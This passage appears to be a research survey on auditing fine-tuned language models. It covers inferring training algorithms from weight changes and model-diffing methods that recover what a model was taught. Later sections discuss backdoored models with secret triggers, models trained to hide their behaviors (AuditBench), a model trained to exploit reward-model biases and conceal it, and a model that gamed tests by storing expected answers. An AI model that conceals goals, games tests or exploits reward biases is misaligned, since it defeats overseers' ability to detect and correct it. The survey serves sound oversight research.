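An auditor could therefore easily mistake the effect of a storage setting for that of a training algorithm. In Altaf's first round of experiments, none of which used reinforcement learning, the weights stayed in bf16 during training. Small updates were rounded away at every step instead of adding up, and 77–98% of the weights never changed, which would usually be read as a sign of reinforcement learning. Altaf discarded those runs and repeated them with 32-bit weights, which left at most one weight in 100,000 unchanged.

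The same confusion arises with published checkpoints. In OLMo 2 1B, 39% of the stored entries did not change during the DPO stage and 52% did not change during reinforcement learning. A 25% cutoff on unchanged entries would label both stages as reinforcement learning. Altaf also simulated the rounding error and found that only 13% of the directions in the DPO update and 3% in the reinforcement learning update were stronger than rounding alone could produce. The updates' stable ranks, 0.012 and 0.013, are far below the 0.336 for noise, but Altaf drew no conclusion about preference training from them because so little of either update exceeds the rounding error.

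A high share of unchanged weights is good evidence that the training steps were small relative to the precision of the storage format. Reinforcement learning often causes small steps, but SFT at a very low learning rate, or training in bf16, could produce the same result.

### Why some algorithms move the weights less

Learning rates do not explain the whole difference in size. *Not How Many, But Which* (Sehanobish and Lovering, 2026) compared the gradients of successive training steps on mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Under SFT, the gradients pointed in similar directions, with cosines of 0.61 to 0.85. Under GRPO, they were nearly perpendicular, with cosines between −0.03 and 0.04. A hundred equal steps in the same direction move the weights a hundred times as far as one step, but a hundred equal steps at right angles to one another move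 them only ten times as far. By the paper's measure, 81–93% of the gradient remained after summing across steps under SFT, compared with 18–28% under GRPO.

So GRPO tends to end close to where it began, and rounding then hides many of its small net changes. Hoy and colleagues compared GRPO with evolution strategies by training Qwen3 4B on four tasks in turn. The norm of the GRPO update grew only from 1.00 to 1.84, and about 88% of its entries were within 0.00001 of zero. For evolution strategies, the norm grew from 87 to 173, and 2–4% of entries were that small. The stable rank was 60–103 for GRPO and 1,078–1,100 for evolution strategies.

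Hoy and colleagues' theory for the larger numbers is that most weights barely affect the task, so evolution strategies wander at random in most directions. The squared norm of the change should then be about α²*dT*/*N*, where α is the learning rate, *d* the number of weights, *T* the number of steps and *N* the number of random variants tried per step. With their settings (α = 0.00075, *N* = 30, 100 steps per task) and about 4 billion weights, the formula predicts a norm of 87 after one task and 173 after four. They measured 87.28 and 173.00. An auditor could therefore learn something about the run's settings from ΔW, but the formula has no term for the reward, so a quite different reward should give almost the same norm.

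Cancellation in the gradient is another reason DPO leaves many weights alone. For each pair, the DPO gradient is the gradient for the preferred response minus the gradient for the rejected one. The two responses often share many tokens, particularly near the beginning, and the contributions of the shared tokens cancel. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (Sasaki and Sato, 2026) measured this effect in five models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters and found that 91–95% of the entries in a typical DPO gradient were near zero, compared with 4–20% for SFT.

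These sparse gradients do not guarantee a sparse ΔW. The result is about individual pairs before training starts, but an auditor has only the total weight change over a whole run. If each pair affects 8% of the weights, as few as 13 pairs could together affect every weight. Common optimizers also enlarge gradients that are consistently small, so weights with tiny gradients still move. Altaf's repeated DPO runs kept the weights in 32 bits and changed nearly all of them.

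### Which way the weights move

The direction of a weight update might be a better guide to the algorithm than its size, because two updates of the same size can point in different directions. Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* by training Qwen3 4B with six methods on the same model-written solutions to about 40,000 mathematics problems. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a pair of narrow matrices whose product is added to them. All six runs started from the same random LoRA matrices.

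Three of the methods, SFT, RFT and RIFT, were nearly indistinguishable. SFT learned from every solution, right or wrong, RFT learned only from the correct ones, and RIFT gave wrong ones less weight. The cosines between the three updates were 0.967 to 0.977, and the models scored about the same on GSM8K, the school mathematics test. A developer could therefore describe the training as reward-based or as plain imitation, and ΔW would be consistent with either description. DFT's update differed more from SFT's, with a cosine of 0.572, although DFT uses no reward and only gives less weight to tokens that the model finds unlikely.

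The other methods differed more from SFT:

| Method | Cosine with SFT |
|---|---|
| GRPO on the fixed solutions (offline) | about 0.74 |
| DPO | about 0.06 |
| GRPO on the model's own new answers (online) | 0.025 |

On this evidence, online GRPO's weight change is almost orthogonal to SFT's. The researchers attribute most of this difference to training on the model's own answers, because offline GRPO also subtracts the group's average reward but ends up fairly close to SFT.

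But two updates can have a low cosine for reasons other than the training algorithm. When Nikolich and colleagues trained twice with the same loss but different random seeds, the cosine between the two updates was only 0.07 at the lowest learning rate and 0.36 at the highest. Changing only the learning rate, by a factor of ten, lowered the cosine to about 0.55. DPO differed from the other offline methods in more than its loss, since it ran at a tenth of their learning rate and on about 1,800 pairs, compared with about 75,000 examples for the rest. Two online methods, GRPO and a variant called DAPO, had a cosine of −0.16 with each other, so being far from SFT does not place an update in any recognizable reinforcement learning region. There was also only one online GRPO run, so it is unclear how much another seed would change the result.

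Each strong direction in ΔW has an input side, the pattern of activity it responds to, and an output side, what it adds in response. The strongest output directions of two SFT runs with different seeds agreed at 0.99, while their input directions agreed at only 0.07, because LoRA's random starting matrices largely fix the input side. The strongest output directions of DPO and SFT agreed at 0.11. An auditor comparing updates would do better to look at output directions than at the overall cosine, although the difference in learning rate makes the DPO result harder to interpret.

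The spread of singular values is another clue. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, trained eight Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, again using LoRA on mathematics. They tracked the effective rank, which falls as a few singular values dominate. It fell at every learning rate under GRPO. Under SFT, it fell at very low and very high learning rates but rose at intermediate ones after about 25 steps.

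To find the cause, Liu and colleagues turned SFT into GRPO one change at a time. They first replaced the reference solutions with the model's own correct answers, and the pattern still resembled SFT's. They then subtracted the group's average reward, as GRPO does, and the pattern switched to GRPO's. Sampling fresh answers from the model during training made little difference after that. Their explanation is that answers to the same prompt share much of their gradient, and subtracting the average removes most of that shared part.

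An auditor with a finished model sees only one endpoint, not the trend across the ladder. A concentrated spectrum is consistent with GRPO at any learning rate and with SFT at several. A spread-out spectrum would be evidence against GRPO, but only if the auditor knew that the run used LoRA and roughly how long it lasted.

### Data, labels and the swapped-label experiment

A mark of preference training or instruction tuning should be missing from models trained on something else. Altaf checked this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 0.5B and SmolLM2 360M on instructions, Wikipedia articles and Python code, with the same optimizer settings and number of training tokens. On Qwen, the stable ranks were 0.097, 0.093 and 0.094, in that order, and the differences were too small to distinguish from zero. On SmolLM2, the data did affect the stable rank, but the instruction-tuned model, at 0.025, fell between the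 Wikipedia model at 0.020 and the Python model at 0.034. Wikipedia text with the words in random order gave the lowest values, 0.042 for Qwen and 0.009 for SmolLM2, which Altaf could not explain.

The signal is no clearer in released models. Across thirteen pairs of official checkpoints with up to 8 billion parameters, the stable rank was 1.6 to 27 times below the noise value, and no threshold would pick out the assistants. Qwen2.5 Coder 0.5B, a programming specialist, had a more concentrated update than the general assistant built from the same base, but at 1.5 billion parameters the Coder's update was less concentrated than the assistant's.

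Training data had more effect on the direction of the weight update. For each matrix, Altaf measured the overlap between the 16 strongest output directions of two updates, where identical sets score 1 and random sets score 0.02–0.04. Two Qwen runs on the same kind of data scored 0.26–0.32, and runs on different kinds scored 0.20–0.22. The difference is modest, and other methods identify the subject matter of training far better by comparing the activity of the two models.

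Altaf then tested whether preference training leaves a mark that depends on the preferences themselves. The experiment began with the Qwen model after SFT and went as follows:

1. Altaf ran DPO on 10,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with preference labels from GPT-4.
2. For a control, Altaf took the same 10,000 pairs, swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random half of them, and ran DPO again. The prompts, the responses and the amount of training were identical, but the labels no longer favored anything consistently.
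3. Altaf tested both models on about 190 pairs kept out of training, to check that one had learned the preferences and the other had not.
4. Altaf compared the two weight changes.

The model trained on real labels ranked the preferred response higher 65% of the time, and a second run with a new seed and data sample did so 74% of the time. The control, trained with half the labels swapped, scored 51%, which is chance. The weight updates were harder to tell apart. The two updates were the same size, with stable ranks of 0.053 for real labels and 0.055 for the control, compared with 0.436 for noise. The 0.002 gap was slightly larger than the 0.001 gap between the two runs on real labels, and about 1/200 of the distance to noise. Direction didn't separate them either, since the update from real labels overlapped with the control's by 0.27 and with its own rerun's by 0.28.

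The algebra of DPO partly explains this. Swapping the two responses in a pair reverses the sign of that pair's gradient at the start of training. If a developer reversed every label, the first update would point in the opposite direction (a cosine of −1), but its norm, share of unchanged entries and stable rank would stay the same, so none of those three measures can be used to tell which responses were preferred.

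The experiment used one model with half a billion parameters, and 65% is a modest level of preference learning, so stronger training might separate the updates further. The control kept half of the real labels, so the two runs shared those labeled pairs. Even so, the result is discouraging for the invented debate case, because Altaf changed half of the labels and the reward model of rival (a) would change only about a fifth.

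Altaf's result may not carry over, because the swaps were random, whereas a reward model and a debate judge would probably disagree systematically, and mostly on hard pairs. Hard pairs also count for more in DPO, because a pair gets less and less weight once the model ranks it correctly by a clear margin. In Sasaki and Sato's tests on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the top 10% of pairs held 44–52% of the total weight after three passes through the data. Disagreements concentrated in hard pairs could push the weights in a consistent direction, and Altaf's experiment does not show how visible that push would be.

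### Internal activity and the cost of reruns

Instead of the weights, an auditor can compare what happens inside two models as they read the same text. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few "features" drawn from a large dictionary. Many features respond to a recognizable kind of text. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, used such dictionaries, trained on the base model alone, to build a co-activation graph of Qwen3 1.7B:

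1. They gave the model 500 passages of general text and recorded the active features in layers 14 and 22 at the last token.
2. For every pair made up of one feature from each layer, they multiplied the two activations and averaged the result over the passages.
3. They kept the 10,000 pairs with the largest averages as the graph's edges.
4. They compared two models by taking the number of edges found in both graphs, dividing it by the number found in either, and subtracting the result from 1. They called this the displacement.

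They then trained the base model several times with each recipe, changing mainly the random seed, and measured how far the reruns were from one another. A recipe's effect is detectable only if its models are further from the base model than from each other.

| Recipe | Displacement from the base | Displacement between reruns | Models outside the rerun range |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.057–0.062 | 0.034–0.038 | 5 of 5 |
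| DPO, 29 steps | 0.032–0.036 | 0.030–0.033 | 1 of 4 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.034–0.039 | 0.035–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

A displacement of 0.06 means that about 300 of the 10,000 edges differ. Two SFT runs from different seeds differed in about 180, so an auditor who compared one SFT model with its base would be wrong to attribute the whole difference to SFT. The SFT models still differed clearly from the base, and the result held on Llama 3.1 8B with a different set of features. GRPO improved the model at its task, but the change in the graph was no larger than the difference between one GRPO run and another. Chen and colleagues call this a failure to detect a change, not evidence that there was none, because the comparison would miss a change common to all the reruns.

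The SFT and DPO ranges do not overlap at 29 steps, and the gap between them is about five times the spread within either group. Two groups of four runs would separate this cleanly by chance, in either order, one time in 35. But the DPO runs used a tenth of the SFT runs' learning rate and a different dropout setting (dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training). The experiment therefore distinguishes two standard recipes without showing whether the loss function or the learning rate caused the difference. The DPO and GRPO ranges do overlap, so the graph can't be used to tell those two apart.

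The number of reruns limits the strength of any such result. If training affects the graph no more than rerunning the recipe does, the base model and the *k* reruns are all equally likely to be the odd one out. The chance that it is the base model is then at most 1/(*k* + 1), so *k* reruns cannot guarantee a *p*-value below 1/(*k* + 1), however large the displacement. The SFT models lay 17.8 standard deviations beyond the average distance between reruns, but with four reruns the guaranteed *p*-value was only 1/5. Reaching 5% takes 19 reruns, all outside the range. A later test used 20 SFT reruns, and all 20 were outside.

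Few auditors could afford 20 runs of a large model, and a normal public release, such as the post-trained Llama model Tülu 3, provides only one run per stage. For Tülu 3, Chen and colleagues measured displacements of 0.33 for the SFT stage and 0.20 for DPO. For reinforcement learning they measured 0.04 with one algorithm and 0.09 with another, while the two resulting models were about 0.10 apart. Without repeat runs, an auditor can't tell how much of any figure would recur.

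The graph of a GRPO model is highly concentrated, but the base model's graph is just as concentrated. In the base model's graph, the top 1% of features receive 42.7% of the total weight. A study of the GRPO model alone might therefore have wrongly attributed the concentration to reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues also withdrew an earlier result suggesting that the mark DPO leaves on a graph grew with more training. They found that they had built some graphs on a different type of GPU, which alone shifts a graph by about as much as a change of seed.

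Measurements tied to a particular behavior may separate SFT from DPO better. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied repetition and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) in Llama 3.1 8B. For each behavior, they found the small set of internal directions that varied most when the model displayed it, then trained the model to display the behavior more or less often. On a scale from 0 to 1, the directions after training overlapped with the original ones by 0.92–0.96 for DPO and 0.69–0.80 for SFT. DPO seems to change how much the model uses an existing mechanism, while SFT seems to change the mechanism itself. When DPO followed SFT, as it usually does, the overlap with the base model was only about 0.60–0.72 because SFT had already moved the directions. An auditor would need the checkpoint between the two stages to see DPO's smaller effect.

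*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison, found that the differences between algorithms depend on the model. It applied six preference-optimization algorithms to Llama 3.2 3B, SmolLM3 3B and Qwen3 4B, using LoRA and versions of UltraFeedback. The six were DPO, GRPO, PPO (an older reinforcement learning method), and three alternatives to DPO called SimPO, ORPO and KTO. One test used a linear probe, a simple classifier used to predict from a model's internal activity which of two responses people would prefer.

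KTO and GRPO made preferences easier to read with the probe, and PPO and SimPO left them about as readable as before. DPO and ORPO made them harder to read in Llama and Qwen. ORPO also greatly weakened one prominent feature in those two models but left its counterpart in SmolLM3 at about its usual strength. ORPO damaged Llama, whose score on MT-Bench, a conversation test, fell from 6.33 to 2.12 out of 10, so some of the internal changes in that model may be signs of a failed training run. An auditor who learned these patterns on one family of models could easily misjudge another.

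### Which distinctions hold

The best-supported distinctions all come with conditions, and most come from small models that the researchers trained themselves.

| Distinction | Where it held | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning leaves more weights unchanged than SFT | Released models, including ones with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters | A low learning rate; training in bf16 |
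| Evolution strategies move weights much further than GRPO | Qwen3 4B, small training sets | Heavy supervised training, which can also make very large changes |
| Online GRPO is almost orthogonal to SFT | Qwen3 4B, LoRA, one seed | A new seed or learning rate |
| GRPO concentrates the singular values, and SFT can spread them | Eight models with 1–7 billion parameters, LoRA, mathematics | SFT at very low or high learning rates, which also concentrates them |
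| SFT shifts the co-activation graph more than DPO | Qwen3 1.7B, LoRA, four runs each | The tenfold difference in learning rate |
| SFT moves behavior-related directions more than DPO | Llama 3.1 8B, two behaviors | An earlier SFT stage, which hides the effect of DPO |

A pipeline with several stages makes all of these harder to use. In OLMo 2 1B, SFT changed the weights by 9.8% of their size, while DPO and reinforcement learning each changed them by less than half a percent. If a change of 0.5% is at right angles to one of 9.8%, the combined change is 9.81%. Altaf found that the whole change from base to final assistant matched the SFT change in size and stable rank to within 0.001. An auditor with only the first and last checkpoints would recognize SFT but could easily miss the later stages.

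All of these studies compared recipes that researchers had run themselves or that developers had documented. None trained a classifier on known recipes and then tried it on models of unknown history, and no other published study seems to have done so. A fair test would vary the learning rate, storage format and amount of data within each algorithm, and would hold out whole developers and model families for testing. Otherwise the classifier might learn only that reinforcement learning runs use small steps, and would then misclassify models trained by SFT with small steps.

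## Reading what a model was taught by comparing it with its base

Comparing a model with its base, which researchers call model diffing, can often reveal more about what the developer taught the model than about which training algorithm the developer used. For instance, if the developer fine-tuned the model on false facts about baking, traces of baking may appear in how the model processes text on any subject.

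Summary statistics of the weight change are little help in working out what a model was taught, and methods that turn the change into readable words do better. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) tried to predict which of five subject areas a LoRA update came from, using the update's norms and similar statistics. On unseen datasets, the predictor was right 41.7% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The confidence interval, adjusted for updates that shared a dataset, ran from 19.4% to 63.9%, so the result could be chance.

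### Comparing activations on unrelated text

For each token it reads, a transformer computes an activation, a long list of numbers that each layer updates and passes to the next. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced the Activation Difference Lens, which works as follows:

1. The auditor runs the base and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 passages of ordinary text and records the activations in the middle layer at the first five tokens.
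2. At each of the five positions, the auditor subtracts the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and averages the result over all the passages. Differences specific to one passage mostly cancel, leaving whatever the fine-tuning adds everywhere.
3. To decode the average difference, the auditor inserts it into the last token of a prompt that makes the model repeat tokens. The model then tends to produce words related to the difference.
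4. To amplify the difference, the auditor adds a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers everyday prompts. The multiple is as large as possible without making the answers incoherent.

One test model was a version of Qwen2.5 7B that had acquired a preference for cats by training only on number sequences written by another model with that preference. The ten most likely tokens decoded from its activation difference included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers amplified the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the answer mentioned a "cozy cat coffee".

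Minder and colleagues applied the method to 33 model organisms (models deliberately trained to have a known property), built from seven chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give bad advice, six played a game that involved hiding a secret word, and one was the cat model. The researchers gave the decoded tokens and amplified answers to a GPT-5 agent, which could also send five prompts to both the base and the fine-tuned model. Another model graded the agent's description of the fine-tuning from 1 to 5, where 2 meant the agent had found the broad objective.

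The agent with the activation results scored at least 2 for 91% of the organisms, compared with 39% for an agent that lacked those results but could send 50 prompts. For detailed descriptions, graded 4 or more, the figures were 30% and 1%. The agent with the activation results found the broad objective for 82% of the organisms even when it sent no prompts.

Minder and colleagues warn that these models are unrealistically easy to interpret. When they tried the method on ordinary chat tuning, which covers many subjects, they found little or no trace. They suspect the traces come from overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, a model can reduce its loss by leaning toward baking even where it is irrelevant.

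To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along the difference with the corresponding part from the base model. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models they tested. The loss on ordinary text fell in two of them, so the constant bias toward the training subject had been making those models worse at predicting it. The third, Gemma 3 1B, had changed so much in fine-tuning that replacing almost any part of its activations did some damage.

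Mixing in unrelated data weakened the traces. The researchers trained on 40,000 documents about a false fact and added varying amounts of pretraining text. Adding 4,000 pretraining texts made the traces much fainter, and with 40,000 no agent averaged a grade above 2. Llama 3.2 1B also learned the false facts less well when the data was mixed, but the effect on the other models' learning was much smaller.

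Narrow training can also hide broader training that came before it. For five false facts, the researchers compared the organism with the original pretrained model, so the difference also included all of the chat tuning. The agent found the false fact about as well as before. An auditor who used this method on a model with a long post-training history might therefore see only the most recent narrow training.

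### Comparing output scores

A fainter trace may still show in the model's logits, the scores it gives every token in its vocabulary before choosing one. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the base model's logits from the fine-tuned model's at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts. It records the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, then ranks tokens by how often they were recorded. This can pick up a token that has become more likely but is still far too unlikely to appear in an answer. The method found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every dilution tested, up to two parts unrelated data to one part fine-tuning data.

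Kocher and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to believe in 52 invented biases of reward models, to exploit those biases and to conceal that it was doing so. One bias was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is inappropriate. The ranked list contained tokens related to at least a third of the biases, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", the programming language involved in another bias. The tokens also depended on the choice of text, and Spanish or multilingual text produced color words, which matched a bias about Spanish answers that mention colors.

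These matches are easier to make when the biases are already known. An auditor who saw "math" near the top could not have guessed that reward models prefer answers that reassure the user that math can be difficult. An auditor can use the tokens to decide where to look, but has to find the bias itself through ordinary prompting.

When a model has learned several things, the token lists can be sorted into groups of tokens that tend to rise together. For a model trained on false facts about baking and about code comments, one group contained baking terms and another mostly coding terms. A third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic training documents. So the method can recover the format of the training data as well as its subject.

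### Reading directions in the weight change

Unlike activation and output methods, the weight change, ΔW, doesn't depend on the text the auditor feeds the models. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) compute ΔW for the two matrices in each layer whose outputs are added back into the activation, and keep the 20 strongest output-side singular vectors of each ΔW.

The auditor uses the directions as monitors. As the model processes ordinary user requests, the auditor measures the cosine between each token's activation and each direction, keeps the highest and lowest values seen so far, and flags any input that falls outside any of these ranges. If *n* harmless inputs arrive in random order, the chance that the last one sets a new high or low on a given direction is at most 2/*n*, so with *t* directions the chance of a false flag is at most about 2*t*/*n*. A model with 32 layers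 has 1,280 directions, so keeping this bound at 1% takes about 256,000 inputs.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitors on models with backdoors, hidden behaviors triggered by a secret phrase in the prompt. Across nine kinds of backdoored model, the monitors flagged 56% to 100% of responses to prompts containing the phrase, and at most 1.04% of ordinary traffic. On three models trained to forget a subject, the monitors flagged 36% to 95% of responses to questions about that subject.

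The same directions can show what a developer emphasized in a released model. The researchers collected the conversations that produced the most extreme values along these directions in OLMo 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Many of the OLMo conversations were requests to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. Marketing was common for OLMo and Llama, and an unusual number of the Qwen conversations were about Chinese ideology. OLMo's fine-tuning data are public, and the researchers traced OLMo's subjects to a collection of shared ChatGPT conversations in those data.

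But the extreme conversations didn't reliably show how much of each subject the fine-tuning data contained. "Midjourney" appeared in 1.6% of OLMo's extreme conversations and 0.1% of its fine-tuning data, while "math" appeared in 1.2% of the extreme conversations and 3.4% of the data. The results also depend on the traffic, since a subject that no user raises can't produce an extreme value.

Translating the directions into words removes the need for traffic. The simplest method, the logit lens, applies the model's last step directly to a direction, as if the layers in between did nothing. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, first multiply the direction by a matrix that estimates the average effect of those layers. They tested this on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5 4B, such as one that brought up whales in response to a certain phrase. With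 the best version of the matrix, a word naming the hidden behavior was among the top ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. Computing this score requires knowing the right word in advance, so it measures the quality of the readout and is not a detection rate.

The controls in this study are more useful to an auditor than the rankings. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a second model on the same prompts, including the secret phrase, but with normal answers. One method, which searches for the secret phrase, ranked it as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The high ranking reflected that the model had learned to notice the phrase, which a harmless fine-tune also teaches. Comparing the suspect model only with its base would have made this look like a successful detection. No method withstood every attempt to hide a backdoor. Comparing outputs or activations works only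 if the backdoor leaves some trace on ordinary text, and comparing weights works only if they are in the same arrangement as the base model's.

Weight directions can also reveal traits that don't show in the outputs. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes text encoders (the part of an image generator that processes the prompt) that each picked up a preference for one color when fine-tuned on number sequences. The preference did not appear in the generated images, but ranking candidate words by how strongly the LoRA update promoted them put the right color first for 14 of 15 encoders. This method can only find traits on the auditor's list of candidates.

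### AuditBench

The designers of most of these methods built their own tests for them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a shared test of 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Every behavior appears in four models, which differ in how they learned it and how they learned to hide it.

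Half of the models were trained on transcripts, with 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behavior mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half were trained on 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional evaluations in which testers had observed the behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues found that, after this training, the document-trained models described their hidden behavior in response to about 51% of test prompts, and the transcript-trained models in response to about 9%. The researchers then trained the models not to disclose it, using either SFT on answers rewritten to hide the behavior or KTO, which learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs. After KTO, the disclosure rates were about 2% for the document-trained models and 1% for the transcript-trained models.

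An investigating agent, run by Claude Haiku 4.5, chatted with each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent had either chat alone or chat plus one of 12 tools, and the researchers ran each of these 13 configurations 16 times per model. The table gives the average success rates for some of the configurations.

| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
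|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, in which the model continues raw text outside the chat format, with a helper | 58.0% |
| User sampling, in which the model writes the next user message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, in which the agent writes the start of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri, an automated auditing tool with its standard test scenarios | 30.9% |
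| Steering the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is another model that writes many varied inputs, runs the target on them and gives the agent the results. The three successful tools need no access to weights or activations, and without the helper they were no better than chat.

The five white-box tools, which read or alter activations, helped mostly on the easier models. On average, they raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models that had learned concealment through SFT, but success stayed at about 34% on the corresponding transcript-trained models. When models had learned concealment through KTO, the tools lowered success by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on transcript-trained ones.

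A likely reason is that training on documents teaches a model a description of its behavior, while training on transcripts teaches only the behavior. The description is close to what the agent has to guess, and some of it may be active even when the behavior isn't. Three of the white-box tools read activations on 50 generic prompts, where a behavior that needs a special setting is unlikely to appear. For example, none of the white-box tools helped with the model that praised Anthropic researchers. User sampling with a helper did, in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model, because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

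White-box tools sometimes helped a lot. With chat alone, the agent identified a document-trained model's skepticism toward AI regulation in one of 16 runs. With features from a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in eight, because several of the features concerned AI governance. With activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words, it succeeded in 14.

A tool that provides accurate evidence does not necessarily help the agent, a problem that Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They found three causes:

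- The agent underused good tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, it never called the tool.
- Misleading output drew the agent away from productive work. Models steered toward honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent followed up on these.
- The agent failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One model wrote code that passed tests by storing the expected answers, and the sparse autoencoder showed features about the format of programming problems. The agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behavior.

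The agent in all these experiments was a fairly small model limited to 25,000 tokens per investigation, and a stronger agent might use the same tools better. The benchmark also doesn't measure false alarms. Every model in it has something hidden and the agent always makes ten guesses, so an auditor can't tell from a 58% success rate how often the same procedure would lead them to accuse an honest developer.

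### Keeping only the strongest direction

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a method that compares a model with its base, which none of the AuditBench tools did. The auditor computes ΔW for each matrix, keeps only its strongest singular direction, adds that to the base model and asks the resulting model about its habits. The idea is that the hidden behavior lies mainly in the strongest direction, and the training to conceal it in weaker ones. The AuditBench models suit this method because they learned the behavior and the concealment in separate stages, and most matrices in their updates have a stable rank between 1 and 2.

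The reduction worked far better than earlier tools on document-trained models, succeeding 85–98% of the time, but on transcript-trained models it succeeded only 18–38% of the time, about as often as chat alone. At best, removing the concealment restores the model as it was before it was trained to conceal, when the transcript-trained models disclosed their behavior only about 9% of the time. The results fit the proposed split between behavior and concealment but don't confirm it.

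A second method in the same work performed about as well without access to weights. It amplifies the logit differences between the fine-tuned model and a reference while generating text, which brings out words that the fine-tuned model favors more than the reference does but would otherwise rarely produce. The reference can be a model with a safety prompt, so an auditor can use the method without the base model.

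### Training a model to describe the change

Instead of interpreting tokens and directions, an auditor can train a model to say in words what changed. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, made 4,760 small LoRA updates, each of which caused the model to bring up a particular topic when a prompt contained a secret code. They then trained a single further adapter, *A*, to work on top of any of them. With *Mᵢ* for a fine-tuned model, *qᵢ* for a question such as "What topic were you trained on?" and *yᵢ* for the right answer, training minimizes

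−(1/*n*) Σ log P(*yᵢ* | *qᵢ*, *Mᵢ* + *A*)

A single adapter is trained with ordinary SFT, except that the underlying model changes from example to example. The adapter can lower the loss only by learning to read the topic from whatever fine-tuning changed in each underlying model.

On 100 updates kept out of training, the adapter for Qwen3 4B scored 4.76 out of 5 for naming the topic, compared with 1.21 for the model without the adapter. The same adapter hardly worked on anything else, scoring 1.25 on models fine-tuned on news stories, where the task was to give the headline. An adapter trained to report the secret code instead of the topic got 0 of 100 right on each of five models. The researchers suggest that finding a behavior may be easier than finding its trigger, because the model only has to produce some version of the behavior to report it.

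*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) got further with a larger model and more variety. Its main adapter was trained on nearly 600 fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.3 70B with six kinds of behavior, then with DPO to favor accurate reports over invented ones. With this adapter as a tool, the AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in the paper's tests. In the revised AuditBench results, text completion with a helper reached 58.0%, so the adapter's lead over the best black-box tool may be only about one point. Model size seems to matter, since among Qwen3 models the rate of correct descriptions rose from 37.7% with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% with 14 billion.

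With the adapter, the model with 52 biases reported 16 of them across 100 questions, compared with two without it. Even with the adapter, it never reported the objective behind the biases, which was to score well with reward models. Correct reports were also less common when a behavior was already present in the model from which the adapter's training began. In two such cases, their share fell from 22–26% to 8–10%, so the adapter may miss most traits that the base model already had.

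Developers of ordinary fine-tunes don't deliberately implant behaviors, and some of the changes are side effects. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) measured how much more or less each of 213 public fine-tuned models complied with harmful requests than its base, in 13 categories. Adapters trained on these measurements could describe changes in models and categories absent from their training data. An adapter that received the base model's activations and the change as separate inputs generally did better than the earlier design. The labels come from safety benchmarks, so these adapters learn to report only the kinds of change the benchmarks measure.

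A general-purpose model can sometimes spot a poisoned model from its weights without special training. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), OpenAI's Astra read the raw weights of very small language models as text, without running them. It picked out a model poisoned during training in all ten runs and one poisoned by later fine-tuning in seven. It could often tell which model was suspicious, but not what that model did.

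### Many objectives, and an oversight method

A full post-training run is harder to read than most of these test cases. The results from diluted training sets and the weak traces from chat tuning both suggest that a run as varied as Olmo 3 Think's would leave little trace in activation differences. Of these tests, the model with 52 biases is the closest to a run with many objectives. Two methods found about a third of its biases. Keeping only the strongest direction of ΔW revealed none, and keeping the strongest two or three revealed three biases. Even this model is easier to read than a real one, because its biases share a theme and the researchers had a list to check against.

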